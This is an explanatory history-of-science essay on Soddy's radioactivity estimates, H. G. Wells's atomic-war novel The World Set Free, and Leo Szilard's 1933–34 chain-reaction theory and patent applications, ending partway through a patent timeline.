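# H. G. Wells's atomic-war novel, Leo Szilard's chain reaction, and whether warnings recruit inventors

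## What was known about atomic energy before Szilard's idea?

In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, the English writer H. G. Wells described a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the novel in 1932, conceived the nuclear chain reaction (the process that drives both reactors and atomic bombs) in 1933, and began filing patents on it in 1934. People disagree about how much the novel influenced the invention. The question has come back lately because some people claim that writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly drew in the founders of AI laboratories.

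### Radioactivity and half-life

In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel found that uranium gives off penetrating rays with no outside stimulus. Two years later Marie and Pierre Curie found a far stronger source, radium, in uranium ore, and Marie Curie named the property radioactivity. A speck of radium stays slightly warmer than the air around it year after year, and at first nobody knew where the energy for this heat came from.

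Most of what was known about atomic energy came from work that Ernest Rutherford, a physicist from New Zealand, and the English chemist Frederick Soddy did at McGill University in Montreal between 1901 and 1903. They found that the radioactive element thorium steadily produces traces of chemically different substances, and that the radioactivity of each one fades at its own rate. *Radioactive Change* (Rutherford and Soddy, 1903) concluded that the atoms themselves were breaking up. The speed of the change depends only on how much of the substance there is, and crowding the material together makes no difference. If two atoms or molecules had to meet for the change to happen, crowding would speed it up, so it must happen to one atom or molecule at a time. And since an element stays radioactive whatever compound it is in, the atom must be what changes.

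A radium atom breaks up spontaneously, throwing out a heavy, positively charged alpha particle, which later turned out to be the nucleus of a helium atom. The rest of the radium atom becomes an atom of a different element. This change of one element into another is called transmutation, and alchemists had sought it for centuries.

Nobody can say which atom will go next. Soddy left McGill for London and then Glasgow, where he gave a series of popular lectures in 1908 and turned them into a book. Soddy (1909), in *The Interpretation of Radium*, compared the process to a destroying angel who kills a fixed proportion of the living every minute and pays no attention to age. An atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to break up today than a new one. If λ is the fraction of the atoms that changes in each unit of time, a stock of N₀ atoms shrinks after time *t* to

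N = N₀ e^(−λt)

The half-life is the time in which half of the stock decays, and it equals 0.693/λ. A quarter remains after two half-lives and an eighth after three. Soddy gave half-lives of 3.7 days for the radioactive gas that radium produces (now called radon), about 1,750 years for radium (the modern value is about 1,600), and about five billion years for uranium.

### A gram of radium and a gram of coal

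Rutherford and Soddy based their first estimate of the energy on the alpha particles. They calculated the energy of each particle from its rough speed and mass, then multiplied by the number of atoms in a gram. If every radium atom expelled a single particle, a gram would release about 24 million calories. But they knew of five successive stages in the breakdown, each releasing at least one particle, so they set the minimum at 100 million. Hydrogen burning in oxygen, the most energetic chemical reaction for its weight that they knew of, releases about 4,000 calories per gram of water formed. They concluded that radioactive change yields at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times.

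Five years later Soddy could do better, because experimenters had measured the heat directly. Soddy worked in grains, an old unit of about 65 milligrams. Converted to grams, his sum runs like this:

- A gram of radium gives out about 92 calories an hour, or some 800,000 calories a year.
- About one part in 2,500 of the radium changes each year, so the whole gram will release about 2,500 times that amount: 2 billion calories.
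- A gram of coal, burnt completely, gives about 7,700 calories.

The ratio is about 250,000 to one. A gram of radium holds the heat of a quarter of a tonne of coal.

Soddy's readers may have come away with a bigger number, because the last chapter of his book put the ratio at "two million times", eight times what his own figures support. The Spectator (1909) repeated the two million in its review. It also passed on the more useful comparison that radium takes about three and a half days to give out as much heat as burning its own weight of coal.

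That second figure shows why radium was hopeless as a fuel. If a gram of radium takes three and a half days to give off as much heat as a gram of burning coal, it matches only about 100 grams of coal in a year, an average power of roughly a tenth of a watt. A one-kilowatt heater would need more than nine kilograms of radium, and Soddy valued a single grain at many hundreds of pounds. The ore was as bad an obstacle as the price. Uranium minerals contain one part of radium to about three million parts of uranium, so getting nine kilograms of radium would require processing some 28,000 tonnes of uranium. Soddy believed the Cornish mines had produced a little over ten tons in the previous year.

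A gram of radium would take 1,600 years to release half of its heat, about as much as burning 125 kilograms of coal, and by then it would be releasing heat at half the original rate. Its owner could do nothing to speed this up. Uranium was much cheaper (Soddy showed his audience a one-pound bottle of the oxide, worth about £1), and weight for weight it holds slightly more energy than radium because it decays into radium. But it releases that energy about three million times more slowly.

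### The missing switch

The obvious remedy was to speed up decay, but Rutherford and Soddy reported that neither temperature nor the most powerful chemical and physical agents available to them had changed the rate in any substance. Soddy reported that pressure, explosives and intense electrical discharges had also failed. Coal burns once someone lights it, and the heat from one piece lights the next, but there was no way to set off radium like this, and no way for one atom's decay to trigger its neighbour's.

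*Radioactive Change* still left open the possibility of using atomic energy. Rutherford and Soddy saw no reason why only radioactive elements should have this store of energy, since radium behaves chemically much like ordinary barium. They thought it probable that all atoms contain energy on a similar scale and that most never release it. They also noted that their failure to control the process reflected the experiments done so far and did not prove control impossible.

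Soddy discussed both points in the eleventh and last chapter of his book. He pointed out that speeding up the decay of uranium and transmuting an element at will are the same problem. The energy would be worth far more than any gold made along the way. According to a text on transmutation at Clio-online, a history portal, a single ton of uranium or thorium would replace a million tons of coal if people could accelerate its decay at will. But Soddy admitted, "At present we have no hint of how even to begin the quest."

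H. G. Wells (1866–1946) read that chapter. He had studied biology under T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, and had made his name in the 1890s with *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*. By 1913, when he was writing *The World Set Free*, he had also written many books on how society ought to be organised. He dedicated the novel to Soddy's book and acknowledged a particular debt to its eleventh chapter, which contains the figure of two million.

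### Splitting nuclei, 1911 to 1932

The next advances came from firing particles at atoms. In 1911 Rutherford, by then in Manchester, worked out from the way alpha particles bounce off thin metal foil that an atom keeps nearly all its mass in a tiny, positively charged nucleus, with light negative electrons around it. This explained why chemists had never released the energy. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons and involve a few electronvolts per atom (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). Radioactivity changes the nucleus, and a single alpha particle from radium carries nearly five million electronvolts.

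In 1919 Rutherford reported the first artificial transmutation. He sent alpha particles through nitrogen and detected hydrogen nuclei, or protons. In the 1920s Patrick Blackett photographed the process at Cambridge in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which particles leave visible trails. Among some 400,000 alpha tracks he found eight that showed a nitrogen nucleus breaking up. Physicists could therefore transmute an element on purpose, but only about one alpha particle in 50,000 did so.

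Most of the waste comes from electric charge. Alpha particles and protons are positively charged, as are nuclei, so they repel each other, more strongly as they get closer. An alpha particle needs more than 25 million electronvolts to reach the surface of a uranium nucleus, but natural radioactive sources supply only four to nine million. Light nuclei repel less, which is why alpha particles could transmute nitrogen but not the heavy elements. A nucleus is also only about a ten-thousandth as wide as its atom, so nearly every particle misses and gradually loses its energy to the electrons it passes.

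In April 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working under Rutherford at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium nuclei using a machine they had built instead of relying on natural sources of particles. The machine accelerated protons through several hundred thousand volts and directed them at lithium. When a lithium nucleus absorbed a proton, it split into two alpha particles with a combined energy of about 17 million electronvolts, more than thirty times the energy of a proton accelerated to half a million electronvolts.

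The beam as a whole used far more energy than it released, because only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction at that voltage. For every 17 million electronvolts released, the machine used about 50 million million to accelerate protons, roughly three million times as much. Better machines might improve the ratio, but nuclei would still repel protons and be small targets, so Rutherford had good grounds for publicly dismissing atomic power in 1933.

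### The neutron

Physicists in the same laboratory had found a way past the repulsion two months before the lithium experiment. Physicists in Germany had noticed that beryllium emits a very penetrating, uncharged radiation when alpha particles strike it. In Paris, Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot found that this radiation knocks protons out of paraffin wax, and they took it for gamma rays, a form of high-energy light. James Chadwick, Rutherford's deputy at the Cavendish, did not believe that explanation. Gamma rays would have needed about 50 million electronvolts to throw protons out at such speeds, and the reaction in the beryllium could supply far less.

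Chadwick supposed that the radiation consisted of particles, and weighed them by the recoil of what they hit. A particle of mass *M* and speed *V* that strikes a stationary nucleus of mass *m* head-on sends it off at a speed of 2*MV*/(*M* + *m*). The speed *V* was unknown, but it cancels out when one compares two targets. For hydrogen (mass 1) and nitrogen (mass 14),

speed of hydrogen / speed of nitrogen = (*M* + 14) / (*M* + 1)

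The measured speeds were about 33 million and 4.7 million metres per second. Their ratio is 7, which makes *M* a little over 1. The unknown particle was the neutron, which weighs about as much as a proton and carries no charge.

The neutron's lack of charge made it important for atomic energy. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, however heavy the nucleus or slow the neutron, and neutrons lose little energy to electrons as they pass through matter. A neutron released inside a solid lump therefore travels until it meets a nucleus or escapes through the surface. Norman Feather, another Cavendish physicist, showed within the year that neutrons can break up nitrogen nuclei.

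In 1932 this still did not provide a source of power. The only way to get neutrons was to fire charged particles at elements such as beryllium, and it took thousands of alpha particles to produce each neutron. Most of the particles were still wasted, now in making the neutrons. That waste would matter much less if the neutrons' own collisions could produce the next neutrons.

In a nuclear chain reaction, each reaction releases particles that cause further reactions. Once it is running, it needs no outside beam, so no more energy is wasted on beam particles that miss nuclei.

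Nobody in 1932 knew of an element that would behave like this. Leo Szilard (1898–1964) was well placed to wonder whether one existed. He had grown up in Budapest, trained as an engineer, and then switched to physics in Berlin, where he took his doctorate under Max von Laue and taught at the university. He was also an inventor, and had patented several designs for a refrigerator with no moving parts with Albert Einstein. He left Germany in 1933, soon after the Nazis came to power, and by autumn was living in London without a post.

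## What does The World Set Free warn of, and what does it promise?

Wells published *The World Set Free* early in 1914, a few months before the First World War and eighteen years before Szilard read it. The story had first run as a serial, with a different ending, under the title *A Prophetic Trilogy*. The first part was called *A Trap to Catch the Sun* and the second *The Last War in the World*, and the novel took its title from the third.

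The narrator is a historian who lives some decades after an atomic war and looks back on the twentieth century as a barbarous time that turned out well. Much of the detail comes from two invented documents, the diary of a chemist named Holsten and an autobiographical novel by Frederick Barnet, a young English officer. Wells added a preface in 1921, and it is the best evidence of what he thought the book was about.

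### What Wells took from Soddy

The "long passages" that Wells says he owes to Soddy's eleventh chapter are easiest to spot in a scene set in 1910, in which a professor named Rufus lectures on radium to a packed theatre in Edinburgh, much as Soddy had lectured in Glasgow two years earlier. Like Soddy, Rufus shows his audience a bottle of uranium oxide worth about a pound. He explains that radium breaks down quickly, that every other element probably does the same too slowly for anyone to notice, and that nobody has any idea how to speed it up. If people could, he says, they would transform the deserts and the poles and make the world an Eden, images that also appear in Soddy's chapter.

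Rufus says his bottle, which contains about fourteen ounces of uranium, holds as much energy as 160 tons of coal. The coal would weigh roughly 400,000 times as much as the uranium, a ratio above the 250,000 that Soddy's own figures support for radium and well below the two million in his last chapter. Released all at once, the energy would equal that of about 1,250 tonnes of TNT, so Rufus is right that it would blow everyone in the room to fragments.

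He then asks why a lump of uranium releases its energy so slowly instead of decaying all at once. Soddy had described the lack of a way to trigger a faster release, and Wells uses this problem to draw readers into the lecture.

Wells also added a listener, a student from the Highlands who hugs his knee and whispers to the professor to go on. Afterwards the student climbs Arthur's Seat, the hill above the city, and tells the setting sun, "We'll have ye yet." Rufus has hardly mentioned weapons. He says a man might carry enough energy in his hand to fight a fleet of battleships, but otherwise he talks about lighting cities, driving liners across the Atlantic and reaching the stars. The promise of power excites the student.

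### Cheap power and mass unemployment

Another character, Holsten, makes the discovery. He was fifteen in 1910 and became interested in radioactivity through fireflies and a toy that shows the flashes radium makes on a screen. In 1933, by chance the same year Szilard conceived the chain reaction, Holsten sets off atomic disintegration in a speck of bismuth. The speck explodes into a radioactive gas, which disintegrates over seven days, and after another year's work he shows that the final product is gold. He is left with a blistered chest and an injured finger. Wells credits the discovery to "induction, intuition, and luck" and doesn't explain the method further.

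The next day Holsten walks on Hampstead Heath among the Sunday crowds and feels like someone who has given a box of loaded revolvers to a nursery. He tries to tell an old schoolfriend, who is more interested in his dog. That evening he wonders whether he ought to publish at all, or whether a secret association of wise men should keep the work until the world is ready for it. He decides to publish, as he always has, because if he burned his papers somebody else would do the same thing within twenty years.

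It takes those twenty years to turn the discovery into an engine. In 1953 atomic engines start to replace steam engines in power stations. Wells guessed the date well, since the Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to its grid in 1954, although that one boiled water to drive a steam turbine, as nuclear stations still do. Lighter engines for cars and aircraft follow. One of them runs for 37 miles on a penny and adds just over nine pounds to the weight of the car, and within three years the old cars have been scrapped. The engines turn bismuth or lead into gold as a waste product. Companies that hold the patents pay dividends of five or six hundred per cent.

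The same engines ruin many people. Coal mines face closure and nobody will buy shares in oil. Gold loses its value, which drags down the banks and every security that depends on it. Millions of miners, steelworkers and labourers lose their jobs, and by the time the war comes half of the industrial workforce is idle. In 1955 the American suicide rate is four times the previous record. Barnet's father, whose money was in banks, coal and houses, kills himself. Barnet ends up penniless in London, where he watches a silent march of unemployed men and decides they are appealing to anybody who might have seen this coming. According to the narrator, no one anywhere had even tried to work out what cheap energy would do to human affairs.

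Wells blames centuries-old laws and governments run by lawyers. In May 1956, a London court hears a dispute over whether one company can monopolise atomic engineering. The judge sneers at Holsten, who has waited two days to give evidence. There is plenty of wealth, but nobody has a plan for distributing it.

### The year of the war

Wells wrote in his preface that he had put off the war until 1956, and later accounts usually repeat that date. *The Influence of Science Fiction on Science*, a blog post about the novel on The Technium, gives it too, and quotes a 2001 book by the physicist Richard Garwin that does the same. But the dates inside the story put the war between July 1958 and June 1959. The patent case is still running in May 1956, and Barnet's family loses its money that year. Barnet then tramps the roads of southern England, remembering that he was flying for pleasure two years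 before, until the army calls him up. The first bombs fall on the night of 2 July. A French diplomat immediately starts campaigning for peace, and the people who listened to him impatiently in 1958 are eager by April 1959. His peace conference meets that June.

Wells was careless about dates. He has French factories building thirty thousand atomic aeroplanes in 1943, ten years before the first atomic engine.

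The war begins when the Central European powers attack a Slav confederacy, and France and Britain come to its aid. The infantry dig in with rifles, as in older wars. Then Central European aircraft bomb the building in Paris from which an elderly marshal directs the Allied armies. The young head of the French army's special scientific corps laughs at the news, because his family and his only sweetheart live elsewhere. Before dawn he is flying to Berlin with one other man and three bombs. He drops two on the imperial headquarters, and the third goes off in the aeroplane.

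About two weeks later, Central European bombs break the Dutch sea dykes while a British army is crossing the low ground behind them. The war then spreads to countries that had no part in the original quarrel. China and Japan attack Russia and destroy Moscow, the United States attacks Japan, and Delhi burns in an Indian revolt. Bombs eventually hit 226 places, including Paris, Berlin, Tokyo, Chicago and the eastern half of London. Wells attributes the spread to fear, with each power attacking to use its bombs before another power uses its own.

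Deterrence plays no role in the novel because nobody had seen an atomic bomb explode before the first night of the war. Scientists had tested the explosive only in tiny quantities inside steel chambers. Governments could not fear a weapon they had never seen work, and by the time they saw it, the war was under way.

Wells thought that small groups would be able to use atomic weapons. His narrator remarks that even before the war a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. By 1959 in the novel, governments want peace but cannot get it, because bands of patriots and adventurers have the simple equipment needed to make more bombs. A Balkan king gets a secret arsenal from a single chemist. The Technium reads Wells as imagining the bomb as a terrorist's weapon rather than the product of a state's industry, but the passage it quotes describes the French airman over Berlin,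 a soldier with official bombs. Wells badly underestimated how hard the explosive would be to make, since the real bomb took factories that employed tens of thousands of people.

### A bomb that burns for weeks

The explosive is Carolinum, an artificial element. Each bomb is a black sphere two feet across with a handle on either side. The bomb-thrower bites through a small celluloid stud, letting in air that activates a coating Wells calls the "inducive". The coating makes the surface of the Carolinum radioactive, the surface gives off more inducive, and within a few minutes the whole sphere is ablaze. It melts into the ground and acts like a small volcano, throwing out steam, rock and burning fragments of itself.

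Its half-life is seventeen days, and Wells explained correctly what that meant. After *t* days the fraction of the energy released is

1 − 2^(−t/17)

If Carolinum were as dense as lead and stored as much energy per gram as radium, which Soddy put at 2 billion calories, a two-foot sphere would hold the energy of about 2.7 million tonnes of TNT. It would also weigh about 1.3 tonnes, although the bomb-thrower in the novel lifts the bomb with both hands.

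| Time since ignition | Energy released so far | Power output |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 5.3 gigawatts |
| 1 day | 4% | 5.1 gigawatts |
| 17 days | 50% | 2.6 gigawatts |
| 34 days | 75% | 1.3 gigawatts |
| 68 days | 94% | 0.3 gigawatts |
| 1 year | over 99.9999% | under 2 kilowatts |

Five gigawatts of heat from one hole in the ground matches the output of several large power stations, so comparing the bomb to a volcano is fair for the first weeks. But Wells has the bombs still exploding when his narrator writes, at least sixteen years after the war. With the half-life he gives, a bomb would give off no more heat than an electric heater after one year, and no Carolinum would be left after a little over four. The eruptions could last longer only if some lumps started decaying much later than others.

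A real nuclear explosion is much quicker. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, nearly all of it within a millionth of a second. The imaginary bomb in the table has about 180 times as much energy, but it would take more than three hours to release as much as the Hiroshima bomb did. People near a Carolinum bomb die of fire, falling masonry and steam, or later of burns from the radioactive vapour. The fires spread for weeks, rather than a single flash flattening the city, and people have to abandon a circle about twenty miles wide.

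### Is there a chain reaction in the novel?

The Technium describes Wells's bomb as "based on a nuclear chain reaction". The evidence for this is one sentence about the inducive, in which an agent starts the decay of the outer layer and the decay releases more of the agent, which starts the decay of the next layer. This is close to a chain reaction. Wells saw that the energy would be useful only if the process could spread by itself.

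The rest of his description fits a chain reaction badly. He doesn't identify the inducive, which begins as a chemical coating activated by air, and neutrons were not yet known. His explosions also need no minimum amount of material. Holsten's speck of bismuth explodes, as do the minute test samples of Carolinum, but a chain reaction in so small a piece would die out because most of the neutrons would escape through the surface. Fragments of a Carolinum bomb go on burning wherever they land, whereas the explosion of a real bomb ends the reaction by driving the material apart.

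In a fission bomb, the number of splitting nuclei also multiplies from each moment to the next, and most of the energy comes at the end. Once all of the Carolinum is active, its output only falls, halving every seventeen days. Its atoms decay independently of one another, as in any ordinary radioactive decay, but about 34,000 times faster than radium's.

Wells described sped-up radioactive decay, with a vague idea of ignition. A physicist could learn from this description to look for a way for one atom's change to set off the next, but not how to find one.

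### The conference at Brissago

Leblanc, the French ambassador in Washington, brings about the peace. He is sure that war will end only when one government rules the whole world. He wins over the American president and then persuades the other rulers, one by one, to meet in a meadow above Brissago, on the Swiss shore of Lake Maggiore. Ninety-three people come, among them nine monarchs, the presidents of four republics, some journalists and the elderly Holsten. The young English king, Egbert, gives up his crown and expects the other monarchs to do the same. On the first day the assembly proclaims a world republic and resolves to seize the world's Carolinum and every plant that can make it.

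Nobody has elected the council. King Egbert's adviser, a former professor of politics, asks about the consent of the governed, and the king replies that people will show it by keeping quiet. When demands for a parliament later grow, the council gives every adult a vote, but members sit for life unless the voters recall them, and the council itself recommended more than half of the first fifty new members.

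Ferdinand Charles, the king of the Balkans, pretends to submit, but hides his bombs under a barn and sends an unmarked aeroplane to destroy the council. Leblanc has announced that the aircraft guarding Brissago will disband, but has secretly doubled their number, and they bring the raider down with its three bombs intact. Egbert then visits the king and tells him amiably that inspectors will search his capital in two days. This frightens the king into moving the bombs at night, under the searchlights of the council's aircraft, and sharpshooters kill him in the barn. Wells is open that disarmament in the novel depends on inspection, control of the air and a willingness to shoot.

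The novel then describes the Eden that Rufus promised in Edinburgh, which atomic energy makes possible. The council feeds, houses and clothes everybody and asks for no work in return. It bases the currency on units of energy, since gold is now a waste product. Less than one per cent of people grow all the food, and most of the others become artists. People settle in deserts and on mountains. The whole world speaks a simplified English and uses a thirteen-month calendar.

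### What Wells was warning against

Much of the book reads like a warning about the bomb. A typist at the Paris headquarters wakes deaf beside the river, crawls towards the marshal she worshipped and finds only his head and shoulders. In northern India whole villages lie dead. A Paris dressmaker, camping in a tent made of carpets, politely asks Barnet when he can go home and refuses to believe that Paris is gone.

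Midway through the war chapter, the narrator argues that the energy people can command has been growing for two centuries, and their power to destroy has grown with it, but their ability to shelter or escape has not. War therefore becomes steadily more ruinous, until even a small group can wage it. Egbert later makes the political argument that separate states imply the threat of war, which makes each of them pile up more atomic bombs.

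In the preface, Wells wrote that the book still mattered for its main thesis, that scientific knowledge had made separate sovereign states impossible and that keeping them might "destroy our race altogether". His warning is therefore about sovereignty. He did not object to atomic energy, and in the same preface he called its release "that crowning revolution in human potentialities". The novel's remedy includes more research, and on the first evening at Brissago, King Egbert proposes to spend the old military budgets on science and to have a thousand researchers where there had been one. Holsten, the scientist who considers withholding his discovery, decides against it before he goes to bed.

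The narrator thinks the bombs did some good, because they drove people out of their cities, shook them out of their habits and prejudices, and left them ready to follow any confident leader who brought food. He adds that something like the Brissago conference would have happened without the bombs, only more slowly. But he concedes that King Ferdinand might have led the same shaken population back into endless evils if his raid had succeeded. Barnet, adrift in the Dutch floods, tells his engineer that people are too silly ever to stop war.

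The novel's weakest step is the one from catastrophe to good sense, which Wells knew and called "a sort of epidemic of sanity" among rulers in his preface. The real war came within months of the book, and he took some credit for predicting the alliance of the Central Empires, the opening campaign through the Low Countries, the British force crossing the Channel, and the absence of any great general, though he said he had got far more wrong than right. Instead of the novel's council at Brissago, there was the League of Nations, which met without the United States or Russia and which he thought feeble. He wondered whether the disaster had been too small or too slow to give people the moral shock they needed. By 1921 he saw signs of a world outlook only in the working-class movement, and he expected a revolution on those lines to be violent and possibly to fail.

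Later history hasn't matched the novel's politics either. Separate states have had nuclear weapons since 1945 without forming a world government, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Wells might have answered that this was luck, and that a few decades of it prove little.

The first readers had no preface to guide them, and at least one took the book as a clever entertainment with some sociology in it. *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) is Scientific American's modern reprint of its May 1914 notice. The reviewer praised the flights of imagination and traced the bomb to Soddy. He also explained, better than many later writers have, that radioactive substances give off energy as they decay and that the results would be tremendous if the decay happened fast enough. Nothing in the reprinted passage sounds alarmed, and its only comment on the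 danger is that Wells described his bomb so definitely that he "almost convinces one it exists". Soddy seems to have liked the novel too. According to The Technium, citing Wikipedia, he praised it in his later economics book, *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt*.

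## What exactly did Szilard conceive in 1933 and patent in 1934?

In Wells's bombs an imaginary "inducive" carried the decay from one layer of Carolinum to the next. In September 1933 Szilard thought that a real particle, the neutron, could do this job. He wanted an element whose nuclei break up when they absorb one neutron and release two. In *Reminiscences*, a transcript of taped interviews published four years after his death, Szilard (1968) recalled having the idea while crossing a London street. He added that the element would have to be "assembled in sufficiently large mass". He didn't know which element it might be.

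Szilard gave this account in old age, describing what he had thought at thirty-five. He was less specific in *England 1933-1938* (1967), a typescript of a book draft from 1960, where he recalled only thinking that a chain reaction might be possible "in certain circumstances". The best early evidence is the patent applications he began filing in March 1934. They contain a good theory of how a chain reaction grows, along with several wrong guesses about what could fuel one.

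### How the neutrons multiply

Suppose one neutron enters a lump of the element Szilard was looking for. A nucleus absorbs it, breaks up and releases two neutrons. These break up two more nuclei, which release four neutrons, and the next two rounds produce eight and then sixteen. If every neutron breaks up a nucleus, there are 2ⁿ neutrons after *n* rounds, or generations. That makes 1,024 after ten generations and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after eighty.

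Uranium turned out to be such an element, but physicists learned this only in 1939, after the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large parts. Of uranium's isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses), the light, rare uranium-235 is the one that works in bombs. The table shows the doubling in uranium-235, using the US government's 1945 estimate that a kilogram releases as much energy as about 20,000 short tons of TNT.

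| Generations | Free neutrons | Uranium-235 split so far | Energy, as TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 atoms | too little to notice |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.4 micrograms | 8 grams |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.4 milligrams | 8 kilograms |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.5 grams | 8 tonnes |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 kilograms | 8,600 tonnes |

The last ten generations release 99.9 per cent of the energy. Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist whom Szilard told about the uranium chain in 1939, worked through the same doubling in an interview for Web of Stories and thought that fifty steps would split most of the nuclei in a chunk of uranium. Fifty is too few, because fifty doublings from one neutron release about as much energy as a large firework.

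The doubling must also be fast to cause an explosion. The heat pushes the material apart, and the reaction stops once the material has spread out, so the eighty generations have to finish before the lump has expanded very far. In pure uranium-235, each generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, and all eighty take less than a millionth. If each generation took a second, the lump would melt or burst after releasing a tiny part of its energy.

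### Why a small lump fails

Some neutrons are lost without releasing others, so the useful number is *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is 1.1, a thousand neutrons become about 2,600 after ten generations. If *k* is exactly 1, there are still a thousand, and if it is 0.9, about 350 are left and the reaction is dying out.

The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a reprinted chapter of that 1945 government report, lists four things that can happen to a neutron in a lump of uranium. It can escape through the surface, an impurity can capture it, a uranium nucleus can capture it without splitting, or it can split a nucleus. The chain reaction continues if the splitting produces enough extra neutrons to replace those lost in the other three ways.

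Only the escape of neutrons depends on size. Neutrons leave through the surface of a ball, which has an area of 4πr², but they meet nuclei throughout its volume, which is 4πr³/3. The ball therefore has 3/r units of surface per unit of volume. A ball with a radius of one centimetre has ten times as much surface for its volume as a ball with a radius of ten centimetres, and loses a much larger share of its neutrons. Szilard's ideal element gives two neutrons for each one absorbed, so the reaction holds steady when exactly half of them are lost. The critical mass is the amount at which losses and gains balance, with *k* equal to 1.

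The material captures neutrons at the same rate per gram in a large lump as in a small one. If it captures too many, no amount of it will sustain a chain reaction.

Szilard worked out the critical size himself. In *Transmutation of chemical elements*, an undated typescript of an application for a British patent, he treated the neutrons as a gas that spreads outwards while new neutrons appear in it. If *s* is the density of neutrons at a distance *r* from the centre, the steady state obeys

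D d²(rs)/dr² + A(rs) = 0, where D = aw/3 and A = w/(af)

Here *a* is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, *w* is its speed, and *f* is the number of collisions it takes on average to produce one new neutron. The first term counts the neutrons drifting away and the second counts the new ones. For a solid ball, the density falls to zero at the surface when the radius is

R = πa√(f/3)

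The speed cancels out. A ball smaller than this cannot keep a chain going, and in a bigger one the number of neutrons grows.

Szilard's equation holds up well against what physicists learned later. In pure uranium-235, a fast neutron travels about 3.6 centimetres between collisions and produces about one extra neutron for every three collisions. With these values, the equation gives a critical radius of about 11 centimetres and a mass of a little over 100 kilograms. The true values for a bare ball are about 8.5 centimetres and 50 kilograms. The equation overshoots because it assumes the neutron density is zero at the surface, but the density at a real surface does not quite reach zero.

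In the typescript Szilard applied the equation to a hollow ball with a source of neutrons in the middle, so he wrote of a critical thickness instead of a critical mass. He correctly said that just below that thickness, the layer could give out a thousand times as many neutrons as the source put in. Each source neutron starts a chain that dies out slowly, producing a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is a thousand when *k* is 0.999. Above the critical thickness, he wrote, "we can produce an explosion". He also saw that water or lead around the ball would reduce the critical thickness, because they scatter escaping neutrons back in. Water also slows the neutrons, which shortens the distance between collisions.

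The patent examiner could not follow this part. Bowstead (1935), whose London office prepared Szilard's drawings and typed his specification, forwarded the examiner's queries. One asked how a very large number of neutrons could come out of a layer if, as Szilard said, their density at its surface was zero. The outward flow depends on how steeply the density falls near the surface, so it can be large even where the density is close to zero.

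### Why beryllium looked right

Szilard could develop this theory without knowing which element would sustain the chain reaction, but he needed one to test it. He favoured beryllium, the light metal from which Chadwick had got his neutrons.

A beryllium nucleus has a mass of about nine units, and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) has a mass of about four, so beryllium contains enough for two alpha particles and a neutron. According to the masses that physicists accepted in 1934, beryllium was heavier than these three particles combined. By Einstein's relation between mass and energy, it should therefore have been able to break apart and release the difference as energy. But beryllium is stable, and people had long handled the metal and its ores without seeing it decay.

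Szilard concluded that something was holding the nucleus together and that a neutron might break it apart. In the typescript he called an element with such a nucleus "inhibited metastable." If he was right, two neutrons would come out, the one that had struck the nucleus and one that had been inside it. He thought a large enough block of beryllium might sustain a chain reaction by itself.

The masses were wrong. Szilard blamed the published figure for helium, whose error the physicist Hans Bethe later found. Szilard had also relied on a measurement of beryllium by the American physicist Kenneth Bainbridge, and a later student of the patents, Gene Dannen, thinks that both figures were off. A tiny error in helium would have been enough, because its mass counts twice. With modern values, in atomic mass units:

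- two helium atoms and a neutron: 2 × 4.00260 + 1.00866 = 9.01387
- a beryllium atom: 9.01218
- difference: 0.00169, equivalent to 1.57 million electronvolts

Beryllium is lighter than the fragments it would break into, so breaking it up takes energy. But if the published helium mass had been too low by only one part in about 4,700, the difference would have disappeared, and if it had been any lower, beryllium would have looked unstable.

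Szilard helped to clear this up. In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers, a young physicist at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, found that gamma rays from radium knock neutrons out of beryllium. Then, with six co-authors, he did the same with X-rays from a tube whose voltage they could vary. In *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard*, he put the lowest energy that frees a neutron at 1.5 million electronvolts or more, but well below two million. The modern value is 1.67 million. He thought this result was part of the reason Bethe revised the mass of helium. The measurement agrees with the arithmetic above, since the rest of the nucleus then breaks into two alpha particles and releases about 0.1 million electronvolts.

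### The energy balance

Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the full text of the government report, which the physicist Henry Smyth wrote), gives the general rule. A nuclear reaction releases energy only if the particles in the nuclei it produces are more strongly bound than they were before. The reaction Szilard hoped for fails this test:

beryllium-9 + neutron → 2 helium-4 + 2 neutrons − 1.57 million electronvolts

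The reaction does happen if the neutron is fast enough, and engineers use beryllium to multiply neutrons in some devices. But freeing each additional neutron takes 1.57 million electronvolts, which can only come from the incoming neutron.

When a very fast neutron of 10 million electronvolts reacts with a beryllium nucleus, there are then two neutrons with at most 8.4 million between them, or 4.2 million each. If both of these react, there are four neutrons with at most 1.3 million each, which is too little to break up another beryllium nucleus, so the chain ends after two steps. A bigger block of beryllium would let fewer neutrons escape, but those that stayed would still have too little energy to continue the chain.

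Uranium fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, and the neutrons it emits carry about two million each on average, so each generation of neutrons starts with fresh energy. Slow neutrons can also split uranium-235, so the neutrons do not need to stay fast.

### The applications and the two patents

Szilard filed his first application on 12 March 1934 and others in May, June, July and September. Together they covered two separate inventions with the same title, *Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements*, and people often confuse the two.

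| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February 1934 | Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot suggest in *Nature* that neutrons may make elements radioactive |
| 12 March 1934 | Szilard files application 7840, which includes both radioactive elements and the chain reaction |
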